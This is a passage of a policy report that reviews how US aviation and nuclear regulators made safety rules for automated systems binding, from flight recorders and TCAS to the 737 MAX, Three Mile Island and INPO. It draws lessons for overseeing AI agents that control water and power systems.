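Aireform's *This Day in FAA History*, a repost of the FAA's chronology, dates the first requirement for flight recorders to 1 April 1941. Wartime shortages made recorders hard to get and maintain. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, postponed the deadline three times and withdrew the requirement in June 1944, according to Grossi (2006), in *Aviation Recorder Overview*. The Board's *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1947) restored the requirement on the grounds that recorders were now available. On 30 June 1948, the day before airlines had to comply, the Board deleted the rule because there were too few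 recorders and nobody knew how dependable they were, according to its *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1948). The airlines' trade association agreed to test recorders in service.

The Board proposed a third rule in November 1955. Supporters thought recorders might have helped explain about a quarter of the accidents the Board's analysts had studied. Opponents put the share much lower and the cost to scheduled airlines at about $9 million over five years. They also argued that, after two failed mandates, the Board should wait for better evidence of reliability.

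The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957) settled the argument with a narrower rule, which required recorders only on large aircraft certified to fly above 25,000 feet. Regulators had little experience of civil flight at those heights, and a recorder added little to the price of an expensive new aircraft. The Board accepted that recorders were too expensive for much of the existing fleet. The FAA's *Installation of Flight Recorders on Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (1960) widened the rule.

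The drawback of starting small was that the requirement then barely grew. The 1957 rule covered five readings, including the time. Grossi recounts that aircraft of older designs, including newly built Boeing 737s, could keep recording only those five for three decades. Investigators repeatedly asked for more, but the FAA kept citing cost. The agency ordered a large increase only in 1997, after two fatal 737 crashes, requiring 88 readings on aircraft built from August 2002.

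Airlines raised different objections to voice recorders. Their association argued that a recording could mislead, since a pilot might say that the runway lights were not visible, then see them and say nothing. The FAA's *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964) concedes the point but concludes that recordings would usually help. Airlines also asked for 18 more months. One with 105 turbine-powered aircraft calculated that the proposed deadline would force it to ground 31 of them, which would cost about twice as much as installing the recorders. The FAA took that airline's estimate of how fast it could install them, projected it over the whole fleet, added two months for engineering and allowed two years.

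Even that was slightly too short. One model failed after 30 to 70 hours of use, so in June 1966 the FAA postponed the deadline by eleven weeks to let the manufacturer repair the units it had delivered.

### Warnings of terrain and other aircraft

A ground proximity warning system measures the aircraft's height above the ground and sounds an alarm if that height is falling too fast. It is meant to prevent crashes in which pilots unknowingly fly a working aircraft into a hillside.

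On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew descended to 1,800 feet where the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 and hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to the FAA's rule mandating warning systems, *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, the agency had proposed it on 12 September, eleven weeks before the crash, because of earlier accidents. The FAA issued the rule on 18 December, almost a year before the NTSB released the official accident report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975). These dates do not support the account in the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, which lists the mandate among the measures that followed from the NTSB's recommendations on the crash.

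The crash probably sped up the rule, but the FAA could act within 17 days only because it already had a draft and public comments on it. Some of those comments said that pilots' existing instruments and procedures gave enough warning. The FAA agreed that they did if crews followed the procedures, but pointed to the crashes that had happened anyway.

The detailed equipment standard came five months after the mandate. Airlines that had fitted a system early had to bring it up to the standard, and one commenter complained that this punished them for moving first. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* amendment of May 1975 gave them until January 1977 to do so but did not exempt them. By October, the airlines' association expected only 78.5 per cent of its members' aircraft to be ready by the original deadline, so the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* amendment of October 1975 allowed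 case-by-case extensions of up to six months.

The FAA says that these systems and their successors helped to cut such crashes from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Better charts and air traffic control presumably helped too. The original device could not detect terrain ahead of the aircraft because it measured only the ground below. In 1995, an American Airlines jet that carried it crashed near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people, because the warning came too late. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) therefore required a version that detects terrain ahead.

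Collision avoidance took much longer. An FAA booklet traces the work to 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Devices built in the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged tests but would have produced so many false alarms near busy airports that pilots would have stopped trusting them. The eventual design, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), uses radio replies from equipment that most aircraft already carried. It estimates the time to the closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which they are converging:

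*τ* = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft that are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds before they meet. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) first alerts the pilots, then issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their instructions.

Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on ordinary passenger flights with the display hidden from the pilots, so that engineers could see the instructions it would have given. Pilots could follow its instructions only in a later trial of about 1,200 hours. An infrastructure operator could test an agent in the same way, first recording the set points it would have written and only later allowing it to write them.

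On 31 August 1986, a private aircraft strayed into controlled airspace over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, and collided with an Aeromexico jet. The collision killed 82 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Faults Air Control System in Cerritos Collision Killing 82* (1987). The NTSB blamed the limits of the air traffic control system. The FAA proposed a mandate for TCAS, a collision avoidance system, in August 1987, and in December Congress passed one with fixed dates. Many airlines and other commenters asked for more time, but the FAA replied in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) that it had no power to grant it. A Senate subcommittee then asked the OTA, Congress's technology assessment office, to study whether such a fast schedule was itself safe. Congress had to pass a second Act to move the deadline by two years, whereas the FAA had been able to extend the ground-warning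 deadline by itself. That difference is a good reason to put a duty in statute and leave its dates to a regulator.

Pilots' reports of near mid-air collisions fell from 454 in 1990 to 194 in 1996, according to the FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2001). This is encouraging but weak evidence that the mandate worked, since the count depends on pilots' willingness to report and other things changed in those years. The mandate also left out cargo aircraft, whose numbers had roughly tripled by 2001, when the FAA proposed including them. TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is close to the ground. An airliner and an Army helicopter collided at such a height near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

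### What an autopilot must do when it fails

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls itself, whereas recorders and warning systems leave the flying to the pilot. The rules for autopilots are therefore the closest precedent for an AI agent that can change a set point.

Section 25.1329 of the US standards for large aircraft, in its present form since 2006, requires an autopilot quick-disconnect control on each pilot's control wheel, within reach while the pilot is flying. In normal conditions, disconnecting the autopilot may cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. Both pilots must get a distinct light and sound when the autopilot disconnects, so that neither believes it is still flying the aircraft. The autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot pushes the controls against it. The manufacturer must also analyse what would happen if the disconnect control failed.

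Section 25.1302, added in 2013, requires the equipment that the crew uses to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. A fixed control loop could meet that standard far more easily than an LLM agent.

Section 25.1309 links the severity of a failure to its allowed probability. FAA guidance gives the probabilities, and the last column below shows what they imply for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

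| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Frequency across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload or reduced safety margin | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 30 times a year |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | Once in about 3 years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | Once in about 330 years |

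The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough historical arithmetic. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Engineers assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different potential catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

No single failure may be catastrophic either, however unlikely. In August 2024, the FAA rewrote section 25.1309 to put this condition and all three severity levels into the regulation itself.

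A failure rate of one in a billion per hour is too low to confirm by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, provided the failures are independent. If ice can block both sensors at once, the failures are not independent and the calculation underestimates the risk.

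Software has no such failure rate because it does not wear out. Regulators instead accept DO-178C, a standard that requires more rigorous development when the possible consequences of a failure are worse. At the strictest levels, developers must trace the code to written requirements and test its structure thoroughly.

### Safety management systems

A safety management system is a company's formal process for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the remedy worked. Requiring one is a management-based rule like the one Montana adopted for AI, but far more detailed.

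The FAA began a voluntary trial of safety management systems in 2007. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, and in August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require airlines to use these systems. The agency issued the rule, known as Part 5, in January 2015 and gave airlines about three years to comply. In April 2024, it extended Part 5 to charter companies and some manufacturers.

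Part 5 requires companies to name an executive accountable for safety, document risk assessments, monitor whether controls work, and let employees report problems confidentially. FAA inspectors can examine all of this, but Montana's law doesn't require anyone outside the company to read its plan. It is hard to say how much safer Part 5 has made flying, because fatal airline crashes in the United States were already very rare.

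Boeing's experience shows the limits of this kind of rule. The FAA had accepted the company's voluntary safety management system, but in February 2024 an expert panel set up under a 2020 Act of Congress found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

### How the 737 MAX passed certification

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat farther forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. The control column then felt too light to meet the certification standard. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

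MCAS activated without a command from the pilots and only when the autopilot was off, so the autopilot disconnect control that section 25.1329 requires could not stop it. Pilots could cut power to the tail's electric motor with a pair of switches, but they first had to work out what was wrong, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft's automated flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

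In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time and needed a second signal, high g-force, before it acted. During development, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and removed the g-force requirement. MCAS could then act on one false reading, and act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing's safety assessment allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor because it rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognise and counter it within about four seconds. A major failure may occur no more than once per 100,000 flight hours, and a single sensor could meet that limit. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single points of failure would have ruled out the design.

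The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted tail movement but not the false sensor reading that caused it. In the real accidents, that reading also made the control column shake and set off misleading speed and altitude alerts, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once. A House committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, and that Boeing had described the result as catastrophic.

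The FAA was in a poor position to notice because it had delegated much of the MCAS review to Boeing. It lets approved employees of a manufacturer check compliance on its behalf, since it could never hire enough engineers to check everything. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to assess it independently. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement of a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements group about the change to MCAS.

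After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China and many other countries had done so.

The MAX began returning to service in November 2020 with software that compares two sensors, shuts MCAS off if they disagree, and lets it activate only once for each genuine event. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed that December, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates work on a critical design feature. The Act also required the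 FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which the agency did in 2024.

The rules Boeing had to meet were binding, detailed and generally successful. They failed in this case because the strictest ones applied only if Boeing first rated the danger correctly, and the company had commercial reasons to rate it low. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* has the same weakness where it leaves each organisation to classify its own agent's actions.

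### What aviation kept voluntary

Six weeks before TWA 514 hit Mount Weather, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), from the US pilots' union ALPA, lists among the crash's main results the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and others report hazards and their own errors.

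The FAA does not require pilots to report their errors, because often nobody else knows that the error happened. A legal duty to report would be almost impossible to enforce and would give pilots a reason to keep quiet. Instead, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days normally avoids a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Reports go to NASA, which removes names before anyone at the FAA sees them. The FAA first tried to run the scheme itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

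Airlines can also choose to join a programme that analyses data from routine flights for patterns such as unstable landings. The FAA promises not to use the data for enforcement except in criminal or deliberate cases. When it required voice recorders in 1964, it similarly barred itself from using the recordings to fine pilots or take their licences.

Voluntary reports have helped fix problems with mandatory equipment. Reports about TCAS rose sharply after airlines began installing it, and in July 1992 the FAA and the NTSB asked NASA's reporting system to examine them, according to *The U.S. Air Traffic Control System Wrestles with the Influence of TCAS* (Mellone and Frank, 1993). Pilots and controllers disagreed about what to do when TCAS instructions conflicted with a controller's.

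European law instead requires aviation staff to report listed types of incident and larger airlines to analyse their flight data, while protecting people who report honest mistakes. So mandatory rules can work here too, if people trust the protection.

### What made the mandates workable

Regulators usually waited until equipment worked before requiring airlines to buy it. The clearest example is the recorder rule, which the Board withdrew in 1948 and brought back nine years later, once a dependable device existed. In 1989 nobody had yet built the simpler version of TCAS for small airliners, so the FAA gave their operators until 1995 to install it.

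A few companies also supplied the whole market. Two TCAS manufacturers told an industry conference in December 1987 that they could meet any installation schedule the airlines needed. The FAA could discuss designs and delivery dates with every supplier, and if one model had a fault, only its manufacturer had to fix it.

The FAA also had to approve new equipment before an airline could use it. For TCAS, each manufacturer's design needed separate approval on each type of aircraft. This slow process caused some of the missed deadlines, but it meant that a mandate could build on an existing approval system.

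Finally, the NTSB could criticise the FAA in public. In February 1975, seven weeks after the ground-warning rule, the NTSB (1975) welcomed it and asked for another alarm, for aircraft that sink below the proper path to the runway. More than half of the major airline accidents in the previous five years had happened during approach. In 2018, the NTSB also asked for voice recorders that hold 25 hours instead of two, after investigators had lacked the recording they needed in nearly three dozen cases (Werfelman, 2018, *A Boost for CVRs*). The FAA has since adopted the 25-hour standard for new aircraft, as AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft* reports.

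Water and power only partly meet these conditions. Switches that disconnect an agent and protection systems that work independently of it are both proven technology. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, compared with a few dozen large airlines, and those water systems buy from many vendors. A utility can usually connect an agent to its controls without a regulator first approving the agent, and no equivalent of the NTSB routinely investigates control software failures at water plants. A regulator could copy aviation's rules for disconnection fairly quickly, but building similar institutions to support them would take much longer.

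### How regulators propose to treat machine learning

Certification relies on engineers being able to trace software to written requirements. A trained model learns its behaviour from examples, so there may be no line of code to match to the requirement "recognise a runway". Aviation regulators are trying to adapt their methods without lowering the standard.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A frozen model can go through something like normal certification, because it doesn't change between testing and flight. A model that keeps learning would need continuing checks. The FAA plans to gain experience with low-risk uses before it moves to more critical ones. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since this can obscure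 the responsibility of the people who design and use it.

A more detailed 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and level 3 systems act much more independently. The paper gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2.

Its main addition to ordinary certification is "learning assurance", which extends the engineering checks to the data and the training. The developer must define the conditions in which the model will work, show that the training data represents them, and test the finished model on data not used in training. In operation, the system must monitor whether it is still within those conditions. At the water utility that switched to a different reservoir, such a monitor should have shown that the new water was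 unlike anything in the model's training data.

In November 2025, EASA moved from guidance towards regulation with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, and asked for comments until February 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, aircraft remain subject to aviation law, but that law is expected to reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is EASA's first step towards including those requirements. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the first one's general framework to particular parts of aviation.

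The 2024 paper covers models that learn from fixed datasets and do not change once in service. It leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it offers no route to approval for the kind of AI that already runs a distillation column at ENEOS Materials and helps dispatch power in Xinchang.

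## How nuclear power made rules for automated systems binding

Before an aircraft carries passengers, aviation regulators try to establish that its automatic systems will work as intended. Nuclear regulators do something similar, but they also assume that ordinary controls will sometimes fail, so they require a separate system that can shut the reactor down. The more dependable this system is, the less a regulator needs to know about the controller. This approach suits AI agents because nobody can yet certify one as thoroughly as an autopilot.

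In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission wrote the first of these rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in January 1975.

### Control and protection

In a power reactor, uranium atoms split in a chain reaction and release heat. Inserting control rods slows the reaction because the rods absorb neutrons. In normal operation, a control system keeps temperature, pressure and water level near their target values, much as a controller at a water utility maintains the chlorine dose.

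Most of the time, the protection system only monitors quantities such as pressure and power. When one crosses a fixed limit, the system cuts the electricity to the devices that hold the rods up. In the most common design, the pressurised water reactor, the rods then drop into the core within seconds. A power cut also releases the rods, which shuts the reactor down. The protection system also starts emergency cooling, because just after shutdown the fuel still gives off heat equal to about 6 per cent of full power. Once a protective action begins, it must run to completion.

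Designers often build four separate channels of sensors and logic, and the reactor shuts down when any two of them detect a problem. One broken sensor can then neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. If each channel has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed, the system fails only when at least three channels do:

4 × 0.001³ = 4 × 10⁻⁹

That is one failure in 250 million demands. But if there is also a 1-in-100,000 chance that something, such as a bad batch of parts, disables all four channels together, the system is about 2,500 times more likely to fail. Extra channels of the same kind would not help. Engineers call a shared failure like this a common-cause failure. Its probability is very hard to measure, and American regulators and utilities have argued about it since 1969.

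### Draft criteria become law

The Atomic Energy Commission circulated draft design criteria in 1965 and 1967, and its reviewers used them to judge applications before the criteria were binding. In February 1971, it made the final version law as Appendix A to Part 50 of its regulations. The commission acted because utilities were ordering reactors in large numbers and it needed a common basis for reviewing them, not in response to an accident.

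Criterion 24 requires designers to separate protection from control, so that the protection system still meets all its reliability requirements if a control component fails. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or is exposed to conditions such as fire or extreme heat. A similar rule for a water utility would let an agent adjust the chlorine dose but give it no access to the device that stops the pump when the dose is too high.

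The criteria include little detail on how to build such a system. The detail came from a consensus standard, IEEE 279, which a professional society of electrical engineers had published in 1968. When the commission made it binding on new plants in 1971, the industry's engineers had already drafted most of what the law then required. This method has a weakness, because a regulation names a particular edition of a standard, which can become outdated. The NRC moved to a successor standard, IEEE 603, in 1999, but adopted its 1991 edition, and by 2018 the society had published three newer ones.

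In 1992, the NRC confirmed that it would not apply the 1971 criteria to plants whose construction permits predated them. It judged that its earlier reviews of those plants had been adequate and that the benefit of applying the criteria would not justify the cost.

### Fifteen years of argument over failed shutdowns

In 1969, a consultant to the government's reactor safety advisers warned that a common-cause failure could disable a protection system. *Proposed Rulemaking to Amend 10 CFR Part 50 Concerning Anticipated Transients Without* (Minogue, 1980) traces the dispute that followed. The worry was that a reactor might fail to shut down after an ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of the water that carries heat away. Pressure could then rise enough to damage the cooling system and eventually melt the fuel.

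Such disturbances happened about ten times a year at each plant, according to *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* (Minogue, 1983). At that rate, the roughly 700 reactor-years of experience available in 1980 included about 7,000 demands on protection systems. The staff knew of one common-cause failure in the part of a commercial reactor that triggers shutdown, and a routine test had caught it. Minogue argued that such failures are too rare for experience ever to show statistically whether the systems were adequate. The staff relied on engineering judgement instead and found them inadequate, while many in the industry thought the risk was already low enough.

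The NRC staff and the industry kept studying the problem. The NRC's *Item A-9* lists five volumes of staff reports from September 1973 to March 1980. In February 1979, the staff asked the industry to check whether a set of proposed modifications would work. The accident at Three Mile Island the next month forced both sides to put most of this work aside.

In November 1981, the NRC asked for comments on three possible rules, which happened to match the three main ways of writing a safety requirement. The final notice in the Federal Register (1984) lists the rule each of the 40 commenters preferred.

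| Proposal | Form | Main requirement | Commenters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff | Performance-based | Show by analysis that each reactor would stay within set limits after a failed shutdown | 1 |
| Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's former chairman | Mainly management-based | Run a reliability programme and make some equipment changes | 6 |
| Group of utilities | Prescriptive | Install named equipment for each type of reactor | 11 |
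| No rule | None | None | 19 |

The other three commenters preferred an older staff proposal or backed none of these options. The utilities that accepted a rule mostly wanted a prescriptive one, although companies often complain that such rules are rigid. Commenters feared that the staff's version would commit them to open-ended analysis, whereas they could work out the cost of a list of equipment. Small water utilities with few engineers might also prefer prescriptive rules for AI agents.

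### Salem forces a decision

On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey correctly signalled a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods failed to open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, before any damage occurred.

The same failure had occurred three days earlier, on 22 February. Staff had pressed the shutdown button because water levels were falling, and the reactor stopped as expected. A later NRC analysis found that both breakers had failed to respond to an automatic signal three seconds before staff pressed the button. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that the company discovered this only on 26 February, when questions from the NRC led it to re-examine the computer printout. The company had restarted the reactor without understanding the failure, even though it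 had a record of it.

Both breakers depended on the same kind of mechanical latch. Dircks attributes the failures mainly to wear made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. The company had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them, and its work orders for repairs in January 1983 classed them as unrelated to safety. The manual button worked because it also activated a second release mechanism in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not reach.

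Like Salem, San Onofre in California had breaker failures, which it reported that March, according to the NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage, Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983). The NRC's *Issue 75* acknowledges that the agency had warned utilities about closely related problems in 1977 and 1979. The agency had asked for responses but had not made sure that its advice became part of binding requirements or inspections.

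The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. In July 1983 the NRC ordered utilities across the industry to test breakers after maintenance, connect the automatic signal to the second release mechanism in two makes of reactor, and be able to record and recall enough data to diagnose a shutdown before restarting.

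The rule on failed shutdowns, 10 CFR 50.62, followed in June 1984, 15 years after the consultant's warning but only 16 months after Salem. It took the prescriptive form that the utility group had proposed, with some stronger requirements. A year earlier, Minogue had estimated that the staff's version would cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant and about $525 million in total. The staff conceded that specifying the equipment would discourage utilities from finding better solutions.

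The NRC compared each measure's cost with the risk it removed. For boiling water reactors, it considered a larger system that would automatically inject a neutron-absorbing solution. This would have cut the remaining risk about sevenfold but cost roughly $24 million per plant, largely because of lost generation. The NRC required automatic injection only in future plants and in those already designed for it. One commissioner, James Asselstine, wanted it in every boiling water reactor.

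The rule did not require a second, different shutdown system at Westinghouse reactors, including Salem's. The utilities had not proposed one for those reactors, so the NRC sought separate comment on the requirement and never adopted it. Westinghouse plants instead relied on the improved breakers and on equipment that starts backup cooling independently of the protection system.

The NRC also left a broader reliability programme voluntary, but said it would reconsider a rule if utilities did not carry out the programme effectively. Commissioner Thomas Roberts objected that the NRC was directing companies to "volunteer" for something complicated and costly that the agency had not properly analysed. In July 1991, the NRC made effective maintenance a legal requirement over the industry's objections and gave utilities five years to prepare.

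### Three Mile Island

Operators at Salem shut down the reactor manually after its automatic system failed, but at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators cut back the emergency cooling that the automatic system had correctly started.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and, as pressure rose, a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape as steam. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

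Emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core, so the staff inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. Because the stuck valve was at the top of that tank, the tank appeared to be filling even as the rest of the system lost water. The staff had learned in training not to fill it completely, since they could then lose control of the pressure, so within minutes they cut back the emergency cooling.

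That decision made sense given the information they had. Alarms were sounding all over the control room, and no display showed the important readings together. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, and about half the core melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says that the small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on health.

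A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and staff there had also cut back emergency cooling. They recognised the problem in about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, but the warning never reached the control room at Three Mile Island. Similarly, TWA's pilots had not heard about United's near miss before Flight 514 crashed.

In October 1980, the NRC collected the changes it had approved into one document. The changes included a review of every control room's design and a safety parameter display, which shows the most important readings on one screen. Utilities struggled to do so much related work at once. In *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737* (1982), the NRC therefore dropped common deadlines and told each utility to propose its own schedule by 15 April 1983. The NRC would agree the dates with the utility and then make the commitments enforceable.

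The same letter separated a short set of basic requirements from the many guidance documents behind them, and reviewers could use those documents as advice but not as law. A regulator could do the same for AI agents by requiring every utility to have a working disconnect but letting it negotiate the date and the engineering. The drawback is delay. In April 1989, ten years after the accident, the NRC was still asking utilities to certify that their displays met the requirements.

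### The emergency data link

The regulator also had poor information. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up a dedicated telephone system for plants to report emergencies. Plant staff read out numbers and NRC staff wrote them down, which took too long and introduced errors.

The remedy was the Emergency Response Data System, a direct link from a plant's computers to the NRC's operations centre. The plant switches it on when it declares an emergency at the "alert" level or above. In August 1989, the NRC asked utilities to join voluntarily. Two years later, about half of the plants had volunteered and just over ten reactors could transmit, according to the NRC (1991). In August 1991, the NRC announced a rule covering every operating reactor except Big Rock Point, whose design did not provide enough useful data. The rule took effect on 12 September 1991 and gave plants 18 months to comply.

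In this case, no accident forced the NRC to act. It tested the link in a voluntary phase, then used the law to require the remaining companies to join. One NRC guidance document set the minimum technical standard for both the voluntary programme and the proposed rule, so utilities that joined early did not have to rebuild their systems later, unlike the airlines that bought early ground-warning equipment. The NRC also supplied the communication hardware.

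*Emergency Response Data System* (Alemu, 2022) updated the guidance on the requirement, and the emergency-planning regulations still had a separate section on the link in August 2026 (CustomsMobile, *Appendix E to Part 50*). The link is narrower than an audit log because it sends readings only during an emergency and is not meant to explain why a computer acted.

### From a worm to a binding cybersecurity rule

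In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer spread around the world within minutes. It reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant through a contractor's connection that bypassed the company's firewall, then spread from the business network to the plant's. Six months earlier, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited, but the plant had not installed it.

The worm's traffic overloaded the network and for nearly five hours disabled the safety parameter display, a screen the NRC had required after Three Mile Island. Another plant computer was out of service for about six hours. The reactor had been shut down since February 2002 for other reasons, and the protection system was analogue, so the worm could not affect it. Staff could still read the older instruments.

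The security orders that the NRC issued after the attacks of September 2001 already required plants to consider cyberattacks, but they contained little technical detail. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, wrote a fuller programme for companies to identify and protect important computers. The NRC accepted it in December 2005, and the companies agreed to put it in place by May 2008.

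The NRC was meanwhile preparing a binding rule. Its staff recommended final security requirements for power plants to the commissioners on 9 July 2008, according to the NRC's *Cyber Security Event Notifications*. The NRC published the requirements, including the cybersecurity section, 10 CFR 73.54, in March 2009, more than six years after the worm.

The rule is mainly performance-based. A plant must provide "high assurance" that it has protected the computers used for safety, security and emergency response against cyberattack. But each company also had to submit a plan and a schedule to the NRC, and the approved plan became a condition of its licence. That gives the rule much more force than Montana's planning requirement for AI.

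Companies had until the end of 2012 to complete the most urgent measures, including isolating the most important systems from outside networks. Most took until about 2017 to finish the rest. In 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule, arguing that it made plants spend effort on many devices that had little to do with radiological safety. The staff had recommended moving new reporting duties out of the 2008 package and into another rulemaking, and companies had no specific duty to report cyberattacks to the NRC until November 2015.

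### INPO and the case for self-regulation

The strongest argument against relying on mandates also comes from the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission urged nuclear companies to set and police their own standards. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

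INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors are experienced staff borrowed from other companies, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. They look beyond legal compliance to management, training and working habits, and the institute gives the plant a grade. It keeps its reports confidential but shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so companies with poor grades face pressure from their peers.

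A typical US reactor shut down automatically several times a year in the early 1980s and less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but so did new NRC requirements, better equipment and the money that a plant loses whenever it stops.

INPO also had powerful support. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. After an accident at one plant, federal law can require the owners of all the others to pay part of the cost. The NRC has inspectors at every plant, and its follow-up to Salem included reviewing INPO's findings and companies' responses more closely.

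Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a severe letter about its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Years of visits from both INPO and the NRC also failed to prevent damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in March 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

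Few of these mechanisms exist for water utilities. They do not pay for each other's accidents, and few customers would blame their own supplier for a chlorine failure in another state. An industry body could still write better technical rules for agents than a legislature, and its inspectors might find problems that a government checklist misses. But INPO's history is evidence only for self-regulation backed by a regulator that can close the plant.

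### The cost of demanding review

Strict nuclear regulation can also keep old equipment in place. At the start of the twenty-first century, American plants still used many analogue controls from the 1960s and 1970s, even though replacement parts were becoming scarce and digital equipment could check itself for faults and give staff better information.

The difficulty was again common-cause failure. If all four channels of a protection system run the same program, they share its errors. In 1994, staff at the Turkey Point plant in Florida discovered that a software error could have stopped the controllers from starting emergency equipment while they were testing themselves. Every controller ran the same program, so having several offered no protection against the error.

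In 1993, the NRC adopted a policy on software errors that could disable a digital protection system. A company had to analyse what would happen if such an error occurred during each accident in its safety analysis. If the error could defeat a safety function, the plant needed another way to perform that function that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. The control room also needed separate displays and manual controls for critical functions.

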